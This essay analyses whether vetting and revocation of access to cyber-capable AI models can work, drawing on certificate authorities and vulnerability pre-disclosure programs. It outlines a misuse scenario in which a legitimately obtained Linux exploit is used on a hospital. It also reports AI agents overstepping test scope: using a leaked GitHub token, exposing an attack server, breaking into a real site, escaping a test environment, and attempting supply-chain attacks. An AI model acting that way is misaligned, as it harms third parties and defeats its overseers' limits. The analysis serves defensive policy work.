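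But most applications also contain code from elsewhere. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes a critical flaw in Brotli, an open-source tool for compressing data. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber and other models to show that the flaw could let an attacker run code remotely in affected applications. A bank testing its own application might find a flaw like this, which would also threaten other organizations that use the tool.

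Permission is harder to check for an open-source library, which may have no single owner who can grant it. The library's license allows anyone to read and run the code. If an AI company treated that license as sufficient permission, every attacker would qualify. The company could instead require the maintainers' consent, but they may be volunteers in several countries, none of whom can speak for the rest.

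A consent rule would also shut out useful researchers. OpenAI doesn't maintain V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, but its staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in it. In one, V8 skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, and an attacker could use the resulting oversized number to read or overwrite other parts of the program's memory. The other let an attacker escape the V8 heap sandbox, which is meant to contain that kind of damage. OpenAI reported both flaws to Google, which issued a fix. Someone with worse intentions could have found the same flaws in the public code and used them against Chrome users.

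Buying a device gives a researcher a strong claim to test it. She could prove she has the device by making it display a token, but a thief could do this too. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system, some of which could be combined to give an untrusted app higher privileges on the phone. A researcher who found such a combination on her own phone could use it on other people's phones.

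Dragos, a company that secures industrial equipment, ran a similar test on a larger scale in a mock power plant. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the plant's software for managing protective relays, which trip circuit breakers when they detect a fault. The flaws could expose the relays' settings and the logic that decides when a breaker trips. Dragos was entitled to attack equipment in its own laboratory, but real power companies may well use the same software.

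The company's own Linux server is the decisive case, because the repair fails there even when the proof is perfect. An attacker could proceed as follows:

1. He rents a server for a few dollars and installs a common version of Linux.
2. He publishes the token and shows that he has administrator access. Both proofs are genuine.
3. He asks the model to find a way for an ordinary user of this server to take full control of it, and to write a working exploit. GPT-6 Cyber's Linux results show that a model can do this.
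4. The model does the work without touching any other machine.
5. He logs in to a hospital's server with a stolen password and runs the exploit there himself.

No scope control would have stopped him, because the model stayed within the system he was entitled to test. The AI company would not have seen the attack on the hospital. It also could not have refused all requests like his without refusing the hospital's own security team, which might ask for the same exploit to check whether its servers were vulnerable.

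Domain validation avoids this problem because a certificate is valid only for the domain the applicant has proved he controls. Whoever controls bank.example can't use its certificate to impersonate another bank's domain, so the CA has much less need to know what he intends. Permission to test a Linux server covers one copy of Linux, but a flaw the tester finds in it also exists in every other copy of the affected version.

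An AI company could narrow the gap by treating shared code separately. A domain token might let the bank fully test its own code, while the AI company would send exploits for Linux or Brotli only to their maintainers. The bank would receive a warning and, later, a patch. This would make misuse harder, but attackers can often work out a flaw by studying its patch, and defenders sometimes need a working exploit to check a fix.

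### When the model leaves the permitted scope

A user can have valid permission and still lose control of the model. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two such incidents from the summer of 2026, both involving professional evaluators who were authorized to run their tests.

In the first, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) told AI agents to break into three connected simulated environments. Its instructions identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It later found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another company.

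In one of its two events, Sol used an access token for the code-hosting service GitHub that another company's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside internet providers. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The setup didn't work, and AISI found no evidence that any real system had contacted the server. AISI had never explicitly told the agents what they could do with their internet access, which it considers a possible cause. Listing the permitted targets was therefore not enough to define what the agents were allowed to do.

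The second incident was at Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities. Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real domain. A model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and operated the site using login details it had found.

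A domain check could have prevented this mistake. Irregular couldn't have published a token on a stranger's website, so software that blocked every host without a token would have stopped the model before it reached the site. Proof of authority is therefore useful even when nobody doubts the user's honesty, because it can catch mistakes about which system a name refers to.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Cyber stays within its permitted scope much more reliably than GPT-5.6-Cyber. In a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, named after the security term for a decoy that attracts attackers, OpenAI counted the runs in which a model exploited a service outside its scope. Without the safety instructions OpenAI uses in deployment, GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its scope in every run.

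If the rates measured without instructions held in practice, a customer that ran 10,000 tasks would see about seven departures with the new model and about 550 with the old one. But ordinary work may prompt departures less often than a test with a decoy, or in different ways. Even 1,400 runs without a failure would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.2%.

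OpenAI made these measurements of its own product, and International Business Times Australia notes that independent verification remains limited. According to a CyberScoop report relayed by The Vanguard USA, GPT-6 Cyber's training also included a simulation of an incident from that summer in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of an online AI code repository. The model may therefore have learned to behave well in similar situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the general model behind GPT-6 Cyber, warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It also lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the limits of this evidence.

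Results from other tests of related models vary widely. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorized target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol, had a rate of only 5.51% in the honeypot test. Its extra training may explain some of the difference, and the choice of test probably explains some too. Astra's 0% score in one test doesn't mean that it would respect limits everywhere. As the article's title indicates, it also attempted supply-chain attacks in testing, meaning attacks that tamper with software that other programs depend on.

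A certificate takes no actions, so nothing in the CA system corresponds to this risk. Root programs are concerned with what CAs and their staff do with signing keys, and their rules would not stop a model that misunderstood its target, so AI companies need separate controls. OpenAI recommends running security work in isolated environments, testing the boundaries of those environments regularly, and adding human oversight for riskier tasks. Its software can also review actions that need extra permissions before the model carries them out, and block those that look destructive.

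### What proof of authority can replace

An AI company can largely rely on proof of authority instead of judging intent when a user wants to test code found only on their own systems and the company can confine the model to those systems. This would help the applicants who do worst under strict vetting, such as students and small firms with no track record. They can still publish a token, and the company could let them test their own website without asking for references.

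Checking permission to test a target can't replace judgments about the user when the work will show them a flaw in shared code, as much of the most valuable defensive research does. The user can later do harm with that knowledge, without the model and without breaking any rule of the test. The AI company therefore still needs evidence about the user's character, and it needs to know who they are so that someone can be held responsible for misuse. It also has to protect the account, because a thief who takes it over gains whatever permissions the owner has already proved.

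## Withdrawing access and recalling what was found

Vetting will let some bad users through, so the argument from certificates depends heavily on its second premise, that a gatekeeper can withdraw trust before those users do much harm.

Suppose a thief copies the private key behind the certificate for bank.example. The certificate will stop working on its end date even if no one acts (expiry). The CA can declare it invalid sooner (revocation). The bank can also replace the stolen key and get a new certificate (repair).

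Suppose that an approved tester uses an unlocked model to find 60 flaws in widely used software and keeps them to himself. The AI company can end his access, but he still has 60 exploits. To undo the damage, the company would have to recall the exploits, or somebody would have to fix the flaws.

| Action | Stolen certificate key | Abused access grant |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The certificate reaches its end date | The grant lapses unless the company renews it |
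| Revocation | The CA declares the certificate invalid | The company closes the account |
| Recall | Unnecessary if browsers reject every copy | Somebody would have to delete every copy of each exploit |
| Repair | The bank installs a new key and certificate | Maintainers patch each flaw and owners install the patch |

### How a browser learns that a certificate is bad

A certificate is a file, and revoking it doesn't change a thief's copy. The copy's name, dates and signature still pass the browser's checks, so the browser has to check separately whether the certificate has been revoked.

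The oldest method is the certificate revocation list, a signed list of revoked certificates' serial numbers that the CA publishes regularly. The browser downloads the list and checks it for the certificate's number. A large CA's list can be many megabytes, which is a lot to download before showing one web page.

With an online status check, the browser queries the CA about a single certificate and receives a short signed response. This saves bandwidth, but it slows the connection and reveals to the CA which sites people visit. The CA's server also sometimes fails to respond. If browsers refused to connect whenever that happened, a fault at one CA could cut people off from thousands of honest sites. Most browsers therefore accepted the certificate when no response came, a policy known as soft-fail.

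Soft-fail gives little protection against the attacker who matters most. To use the bank's stolen key, the thief must get between the customer and the bank, for example by running the café's wireless network. From there he can block the browser's request to the CA. The browser gets no answer, accepts the certificate and shows the customer the false site. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared this in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Chrome stopped making most of these checks and instead sent its users a short list of selected revocations.

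In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), Liu and colleagues found that CAs had revoked about 8% of the certificates that websites were still using. None of the mobile browsers they tested checked for revocation. So for years, even if a CA revoked a certificate promptly, many people's browsers would still accept it.

Firefox now has a better method, CRLite, which Larisch and colleagues proposed in 2017. It compresses every known revocation into a file small enough to send to every browser in advance. The original design works like this:

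1. Mozilla collects the revocation lists and uses the public Certificate Transparency logs to learn which certificates exist.
2. It puts the revoked certificates into a Bloom filter, a compact summary that never misses an item on the list but sometimes flags one that isn't on it.
3. It runs all the good certificates through the filter and notes which ones the filter wrongly flags. Those go into a second, smaller filter of exceptions.
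4. The second filter makes a few mistakes of its own, so a third corrects those, and so on until none are left.
5. Firefox downloads the filters and regular updates, and then checks certificates on the user's own machine.

The browser sends no query, so the thief in the café has nothing to block and the CA doesn't learn which sites the user visits. The original design fit the status of 30 million certificates into about 10 megabytes. In 2025, some three decades after browsers began checking certificates, Mozilla turned the system on for desktop users, using a newer, more compact kind of filter.

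### DigiCert's 83,000 certificates

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of CAs and browser makers, sets deadlines for revoking certificates. A CA has 24 hours if, for example, somebody has stolen the private key or the CA finds that it can't rely on its check of who controls the domain. It has five days for many less urgent faults.

In July 2024 DigiCert discovered that it had been doing one of its domain checks wrongly since August 2019. In this version of the token check, the customer creates a DNS record whose name contains the random token, and the rules require an underscore in front of the token. DigiCert's software had sometimes left the underscore out. The rule exists because some services let strangers create their own names under a shared domain. Ordinary website names can't contain underscores, so a stranger can't pass the check just by registering the token as a name. Abuse was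 very unlikely, but the rules still required DigiCert to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours.

DigiCert counted 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, many of whom couldn't install replacements in a day. The health-payments company Alegeus obtained a temporary restraining order from a US federal court that stopped DigiCert from revoking its certificates. The order covered only Alegeus. Other customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, warned that revocation would interrupt essential services, so DigiCert gave customers in exceptional circumstances until August 3, about five days after its first notice.

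AI companies should be much better than CAs at ending access. Revoking an honest site's certificate before it has a new one can take the site offline, which gives everyone involved a reason to wait. An AI company's decision is easier because closing a defender's account doesn't take other people's websites offline, though it does interrupt the defender's work, perhaps badly if the company has made a mistake or is following a government's order. The company also runs the service itself, so it can refuse the next request without waiting for anyone to download a revocation list.

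### Why a late revocation still helps

Even slow revocation does some good on the web, because a thief who has stolen a bank's key still needs each new victim's browser to accept the bank's certificate. Once a browser receives notice of the revocation, it rejects the certificate, however many copies of the key the thief has made. He also can't use the certificate after it expires, which is partly why root programs have been shortening certific lifetimes. Revocation doesn't recover the passwords he has already stolen, but the bank can reset them.

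Code signing is closer to the AI case because a signed program still exists after its certificate is revoked. Windows normally keeps accepting programs that a publisher signed before the revocation date, as long as a trusted timestamp shows when they were signed. Otherwise, one revocation could invalidate the signatures on years of legitimate software. A CA that learns of malware can backdate the revocation to before the first malicious signature, and Windows will then reject that signature wherever it checks. This in effect recalls a program the criminal had already made, though it may still run for a user who ignores the warnings.

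An exploit, which is code that makes a flawed program misbehave, works without anyone's acceptance. It can work on a hospital's server regardless of where it came from. Closing the attacker's account leaves the flaw in place, and he can also sell copies of the exploit. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers many properties that scholars have attributed to cyber conflict, including that capabilities are easy to copy and that they are transitory. The ease of copying makes recall close to impossible. Defenders still have some hope because an exploit loses its value once people fix the flaw.

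### How fast the findings pile up

Closing an account promptly is no longer enough, because AI agents can find flaws in days rather than months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the timings for the Linux search that OpenAI's own researchers ran in mid-October 2026, which produced the 948 exploits. AI agents first picked out the roughly 7% of the Linux kernel's code that mattered for security and that ordinary users could reach. Within 12 hours, a second group of agents had listed 2,308 possible flaws in that code. A third group spent 30 hours trying to trigger them in isolated virtual machines and succeeded with 1,724.

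Other agents then attacked machines with a normal distribution's protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working exploits, using 948 distinct flaws, that gave an ordinary user full control. The whole project, including manual analysis, took ten days and cost $1.21 million in model use, or about $1,280 per distinct flaw.

At that average price, 60 exploits would cost roughly $77,000. An approved customer who spent over a million dollars attacking Linux in a week would probably attract attention, but spending $77,000 might look like an ordinary testing contract. A smaller OpenAI run against a specially hardened kernel produced 21 exploits in 112 hours for $32,936. That is just under five days, so an AI company that took the full length of the CAs' longer deadline to withdraw access could act after the exploits were finished, even if the deadline started with the user's first request. A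 dishonest customer would probably work more slowly than OpenAI's staff, who built the pipeline and faced no outside reviewer. These exploits also require some kind of account on the target machine, so an attacker needs a stolen password or another flaw to get in.

### How long a withheld exploit lasts

The tester's 60 exploits lose their value as other people find the same flaws and get them fixed. Call the number he starts with N, and let q be the share of the remaining flaws that others rediscover and get patched each year. After t years, the number still usable is

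N(1 − q)^t

Two studies from 2017 suggest values for q. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had acquired while the software's makers were still unaware of the flaws. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities in browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that two or more parties independently find 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year.

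The last row of this table assumes a much higher rate, to allow for AI.

| Yearly share rediscovered and patched (q) | Left after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, upper figure) | 57 | 48 | 38 |
| 80% (assumed) | 40 | 12 | 2 |

Even if 80% of the 60 flaws are fixed within a year, the attacker still has two-thirds of his exploits after three months and a dozen after a year, and he may need only one. If whether one flaw gets fixed doesn't affect the others, the chance that all 60 are fixed within a year is less than one in 100,000.

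The two studies' results differ partly because they looked at different flaws. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws from a group that kept its exploits secret and had reason to prefer ones that would last. Herr and colleagues studied flaws found by people who report them and who may search the same popular places. The flaws a malicious user has collected could resemble either set.

The fixed yearly rate is a simplification too. Ablon and Bogart put an exploit's average life at 6.9 years, but a constant rate of 5.7% a year would imply about 17 years. A constant rate that matched the 6.9-year average would leave about 52 of the 60 after one year. The 5.7% rate therefore probably makes stockpiles look longer-lasting than they are.

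For the person under attack, a rediscovered flaw is gone only after someone reports it, a maintainer patches it and the machine's owner installs the patch. If others rediscover 80% of the flaws in a year but patches for only half of those are installed on a particular hospital's server, q for that hospital is 40%, and 36 exploits still work there. Rediscovery by a second attacker doesn't count, because the flaw stays open and more attackers can use it.

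### Are AI users finding the same flaws?

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 studies for AI-assisted research, but individual cases show people finding the same flaws within days of each other. The Hacker News' *DirtyDecrypt PoC Released for Linux Kernel CVE-2026-31635 LPE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a team that reported a Linux flaw on May 9 and learned from the maintainers that they had already patched it in the main version of the kernel. In October Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, sent several Linux reports to a public mailing list by mistake. According to Phoronix's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List*, another source had reported one of these flaws to the kernel's developers a week earlier.

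OpenAI's Linux run provides something closer to a rate. By the end of the ten days, kernel developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws, and people were reporting or discussing another 299 in public. The remaining 588 match the number that OpenAI called previously unknown, so others apparently knew about 360 of the flaws, or 38%. That is a large overlap for ten days, but it isn't a yearly rate, because others may have known about some of the 360 before the run began. Linux also gets far more attention than most software.

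In April Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, wrote that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* contrasts this with developer Greg Dahlman's point that Linux embargoes last at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a new model, so using a model on a secret flaw is unlikely to reveal it to the model's other users. But two people who give the same model the same code can find the same flaw even if nothing leaks through training data.

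Two users are less likely to find the same flaws if one of them has a weaker model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely deployed software. If a dishonest user gets the strongest model before most defenders do, few people will be able to rediscover his best findings until they have a comparable model. Trusted-access programs create this gap deliberately to help honest members get ahead of attackers, but it also makes it harder for others to find the flaws that a dishonest member keeps secret.

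Anthropic says that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and that one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27. We can't infer from these examples how long flaws last on average, because flaws that people fixed quickly were no longer there to find. But they show that a subtle flaw can survive decades of expert attention, so much of what a new model finds might otherwise have stayed hidden for years.

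### Can honest defenders cancel the rest?

Someone defending the premise could accept all this and still argue that mass discovery works as a partial recall. A bad user's exploits work only until someone else fixes the flaws, and thousands of honest defenders are now searching the same code. Each fix disables every exploit that depends on that flaw, including those nobody knows about. The AI company wouldn't need to know what the bad user had found, or that he existed.

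The number of flaws found makes this sound plausible. Anthropic reported on May 22 that Glasswing's partners had found their first 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but it gave no total for how many they had fixed. Anthropic had separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it published counts for each stage of that work. The table shows those counts beside OpenAI's Linux figures.

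| Stage | Anthropic's open-source scan | OpenAI's Linux run |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 rated high or critical | 2,308 possible flaws |
| Checked | 1,752 reviewed; 1,094 confirmed high or critical | 1,724 reproduced; 948 exploited |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 | 304 critical findings |
| Patched | 75 | 61 of the 948 after ten days |
| Installed on users' machines | No count | No count |

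Not every row is strictly a subset of the one above. For example, the 530 disclosures include flaws that only the model had rated, because some maintainers asked Anthropic for unreviewed reports. But the numbers fall steeply in both columns. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them, or about 14%. That is about 2% of the nearly 3,900 genuine high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic expected the scan to yield.

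The May figures were early, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thought it was missing some fixes that were made without an announcement. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed flaws.

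OpenAI's run shows how much such a recall can achieve in ten days. Suppose a dishonest user had found the same 948 flaws at the start. By the end, patches would have blocked 61 of his exploits, or 6%, and only on machines that had installed them. Developers were preparing patches for another 43. The remaining 887 exploits, including those 43, would still have worked on a fully updated system.

OpenAI then began reporting its findings, the most serious first. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) gives the same figure of 304 critical findings disclosed, each with a candidate patch. Even if all of them were among the 588 previously unknown flaws, OpenAI still had up to 284 to report. OpenAI also has people review every exploit and patch before sending anything to the maintainers. This takes time, but in one early run, 20 of the agents' 200 claimed exploits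 worked through a different unknown flaw from the one they were meant to test. A maintainer who received such a report might have fixed the wrong flaw.

The recall could be much more effective over a year. If fixes continued at 6% every ten days, only about 9% of the 948 flaws would be left, so the assumed q of 80% isn't unreasonable for the Linux kernel. The first ten days may not be representative, since developers were already working on some of those fixes. But Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was cautiously hopeful on November 8. He wrote that fixes were now outpacing new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

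Firefox shows that the process can work well when one organization controls the code and has the staff to fix it. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview helped it find in Firefox 150, and it has since patched the 81 high-severity ones that GPT-6 Cyber found. But the earlier search missed those 81, unless newer code introduced them. The same may be true of Linux. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 privilege-escalation flaws in a popular operating system kernel that OpenAI did not name. If that kernel was Linux, a newer model found hundreds more within about two months. Defenders who have searched a program once therefore can't assume that attackers' exploits for it no longer work.

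### From a patch to a protected machine

A patch in the public source code doesn't protect users until they install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* covers one of the flaws that the Zero Day Initiative posted by mistake. A working exploit for it was public before any fix had reached the main kernel. TuxCare, a company that supports Linux systems, used the exploit to take full control of machines running several versions of AlmaLinux, CloudLinux, Debian and Ubuntu. By October 23, AlmaLinux was testing patched kernels but had not released them for production use. Even after a release, each owner has to install the new kernel and usually restart the machine, which a hospital may put off for weeks.

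Developers had also missed this flaw in May, when they fixed a group of related flaws called Dirty Frag but did not cover every path to the same mistake. Anyone who had privately found the remaining path would still have had a working exploit after that fix.

Patches can help attackers too. On May 5, developers merged a fix for one of the Dirty Frag flaws into the public code. The Hacker News quotes a researcher who read the change, recognized its purpose and built an exploit from it, unaware that the details were under embargo. Vetted groups that learn of flaws early can prepare their updates in advance, but everyone else is most exposed after a fix is published and before they install it.

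OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced a program to help open-source maintainers, acknowledges that finding vulnerabilities is not enough to protect users. In June Anthropic likewise said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches. This later work would be worth doing even if every approved user were honest. If an AI company has approved a dishonest user, it is also about the only way to recall the vulnerabilities that user found.

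If the company keeps a record of the model's output, it can make that recall more precise by looking up what a banned user found and sending those flaws to the maintainers first. At Anthropic's average of two weeks per serious flaw, this would be far quicker than waiting for somebody to rediscover them. It fails if the company doesn't retain the customer's data, or if the user took only a hint from the model and finished the work elsewhere. OpenAI expects that less capable models may be able to write exploits once a flaw is known.

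Some of what a user learns will remain useful after any patch. In a sample of 166 of OpenAI's Linux exploits, its researchers found ten techniques that neither they nor the outside experts they consulted had seen before. A technique is a way of turning one kind of mistake into control of the machine, so it may work on other flaws after developers fix the first. OpenAI left the details out of its report for safety reasons, but a dishonest user who had received them from the model could keep using the techniques after losing his account.

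### Do attackers need more exploits?

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe doubts that having more unknown flaws to exploit helps attackers much. In his experience, testers hired to break into a company nearly always succeed, and real attackers can generally get into networks when they choose. He argues that if a lack of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back, AI tools should already have caused a visible surge in breaches, and he sees none. On this view, a rogue tester's 60 exploits add little to what criminals can already do.

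Saxe is probably right about many targets. A criminal with a stolen password for a poorly run network may not need an unknown flaw. New exploits matter more against organizations that install every update and watch their systems closely, and these are often the ones whose failure would harm the most people. The numbers have also changed since the spring. ITPro cites October figures from Google's threat intelligence group showing that monthly vulnerability disclosures had more than doubled since the start of the year and that the number of vulnerabilities under attack was rising similarly. Those figures don't refute Saxe, because they count flaws rather than successful break-ins, and attackers may have learned of many of the flaws from published patches.

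If Saxe is right, AI companies can worry less about exploits they can't recall, but they would also have less reason to restrict the models, as he concludes. The case for vetting defenders depends on the belief that a new exploit in the wrong hands can do serious harm. Anyone who accepts that has to expect the harm to continue after the company closes the account, until every vulnerable machine is patched.

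## Vetted groups that receive vulnerability details early

Software makers were sharing vulnerability details with selected defenders long before AI companies began vetting defenders. A company about to fix a flaw may describe it to them first, so that they have protections ready when the public finds out. Any of these defenders could use the description to attack people, or sell it, and the company couldn't take the information back by expelling them. In this respect, sharing a flaw early resembles granting AI access more closely than issuing a certificate does.

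The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), the Xen Project's pre-disclosure list and the linux-distros mailing list all give vetted members vulnerability details before the public gets them, and all three publish their rules.

### Microsoft's program for security companies

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one Tuesday a month, and attackers study the fixes to find the flaws they repair. Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), explained that antivirus companies had been racing attackers to find these flaws, and that Microsoft started MAPP in 2008 to help these companies.

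Members receive a technical description of the flaw and guidance on recognizing a file or network message that would trigger it. Microsoft sometimes adds a proof of concept, a harmless file that triggers the flaw, so that members can test their products. An antivirus maker can then block malicious documents on computers whose owners haven't installed the fix. Members aren't allowed to release these protections before the fix comes out.

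Microsoft admits companies that sell security products or services protecting its customers. They must sign a nondisclosure agreement, use the data to build their own protections, and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also tell Microsoft about any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties. Microsoft rejects companies that make tools for attacking networks, including penetration-testing tools. Many of the testers who want an unlocked AI model use or build such tools, so an AI company that copied this rule would exclude some of the people its higher tiers are for.

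A member's record and the laws it must obey determine how much warning it gets. A company whose country requires it to report vulnerabilities gets six hours' notice and no proof of concept. Members without such a duty can get 24 hours, and experienced ones that share data about attacks can get five days. Microsoft also invites a few highly trusted members to test its guidance.

Ten days after the monthly release, each member sends Microsoft a report on how useful the data was. After 30 days it sends another, listing the flaws it built protections for and what those protections detected. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that fall short.

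### A proven breach and a suspected leak

On March 13, 2012, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows' remote-desktop software. Two days later it learned of public code that used the flaw to crash computers. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code's details appeared to match what it had given MAPP members.

*MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced in May that Microsoft had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese member, for breaching its nondisclosure agreement. Microsoft would not explain how it had identified DPTech or exactly what the company had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. The public never learned how the details got out. The expulsion kept DPTech from receiving later warnings, and Microsoft also tightened its controls, but neither step removed the code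 from the internet. Windows users were protected only if they installed the fix, which had come out before the code.

The 2025 case is less clear. In May, a researcher at a hacking contest demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within organizations. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* cites Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, which ran the contest, as saying that MAPP members received notices on June 24, July 3 and July 7. ProPublica dates Microsoft's patch to July 8, so the two July notices fit the program's five-day and 24-hour tiers. The June notice came earlier than either tier allows, perhaps because it went to the invited testers.

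Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that attackers were trying to exploit flaws in SharePoint by July 7. It attributes the attempts to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China, and says the third group began using the flaws to install ransomware on July 18. A week later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that Microsoft was investigating whether details of the flaws had leaked from MAPP.

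The dates make a leak plausible, because attackers who began on July 7 can't have learned of the flaw from a patch released the next day. But they could have found it themselves or heard about it from someone outside MAPP. The attacks could also have spread without a leak. The July patch didn't fully fix the flaw, according to Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025), so even organizations that installed it promptly remained exposed.

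Microsoft restricted the program that same month. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), the limits applied to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. These members would no longer get proof-of-concept code. They would get "a more general written description" when the patch came out, Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reported. The present six-hour tier is slightly more generous than that. In June 2026 Microsoft still listed Alibaba, Baidu and several other Chinese companies as members, so it had not expelled them as a group.

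These restrictions make sense even if every Chinese member was honest, because the law may still require an honest company to tell its government, so they don't prove that anyone leaked. Anthropic has a similar concern when it considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over access.

### The Xen Project's pre-disclosure list

Xen is an open-source hypervisor, a program that lets one computer run many separate virtual machines. Hosting companies use it to rent space on the same computer to different customers. A flaw in Xen could let one customer break into another's virtual machine, and a hosting company may need days to update all its computers.

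The project therefore warns a list of organizations in advance. Under the Xen Project's *Security policy*, the list is open to public hosting companies, vendors of Xen-based systems, distributors of operating systems that support Xen, and very large users, meaning those with roughly 300,000 virtual machines or more. Volunteer projects can qualify too. A project with two or three developers who each work three or four hours a week will very likely be accepted, while a project with one person who spends a few hours a month on it probably won't.

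Applicants write to a public mailing list and link to public web pages showing that they offer a real service and use Xen. They must also give outsiders a confidential way to report flaws to them. The security team cannot accept an incomplete application. It posts its decisions publicly, and applicants can appeal. The project publishes the names of its members, about 75 in all, including Amazon, Oracle, Huawei and Debian.

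Members get a description of the flaw and the patches, usually two working weeks before the public does. Until then, they may tell their users only that an issue exists, its reference number and the planned publication date. The security team normally lets them install the patch on their own systems early, and refuses only where a visible change in a patched system might help someone rediscover the flaw. If attackers are already using the flaw, the project publishes everything immediately. Its policy specifies no penalty for members that leak.

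These rules are partly a response to problems in 2014. While a flaw numbered XSA-108 was under embargo, hosting companies wanted to warn customers that their machines would restart. Some had already done so, believing the rules allowed it, and others asked permission. In the Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities*, the security team admitted that the policy had been unclear about such warnings and about who qualified for membership. Organizations were also applying to join during the embargo. The policy's change log records 24 new members between September 26 and 30, which appears to have more than doubled the list. Many were ordinary hosting companies with a good reason to want the patch, but the team had to judge them quickly, when an attacker would also have had the most to gain from joining. The Xen Project then made applications public and the criteria easier for outsiders to check.

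### The linux-distros list

Most users get Linux through distributions such as Debian or Ubuntu, which package the kernel with other software and issue their own updates. The linux-distros mailing list lets the distributions' security teams work together on updates for the same flaw. Openwall, a security project, runs this list and a similar one that also covers other Unix-like systems.

Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes to 14 days, preferably fewer than seven. In 2012 Openwall allowed up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that the details would come out early in the week. Anyone reporting a kernel flaw must first go to the kernel's security team and wait for a fix, so the 14 days are for distributing the fix rather than writing it.

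To join, a distribution needs users outside its own organization and at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Openwall reasons that if a team takes far longer than ten days to fix a flaw, a few days' warning won't help its users much. Someone already on the list, or a longtime participant in the public discussion who is independent of the applicant, must also vouch for at least one of the people joining.

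Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users and, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential systems. They can't tell customers, or even colleagues elsewhere in the same company. If a member leaks something, it must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw. It must then investigate, find out how far the information spread, and explain how it will prevent another leak. This process relies on the member's honesty, so it works better for accidental leaks than deliberate ones.

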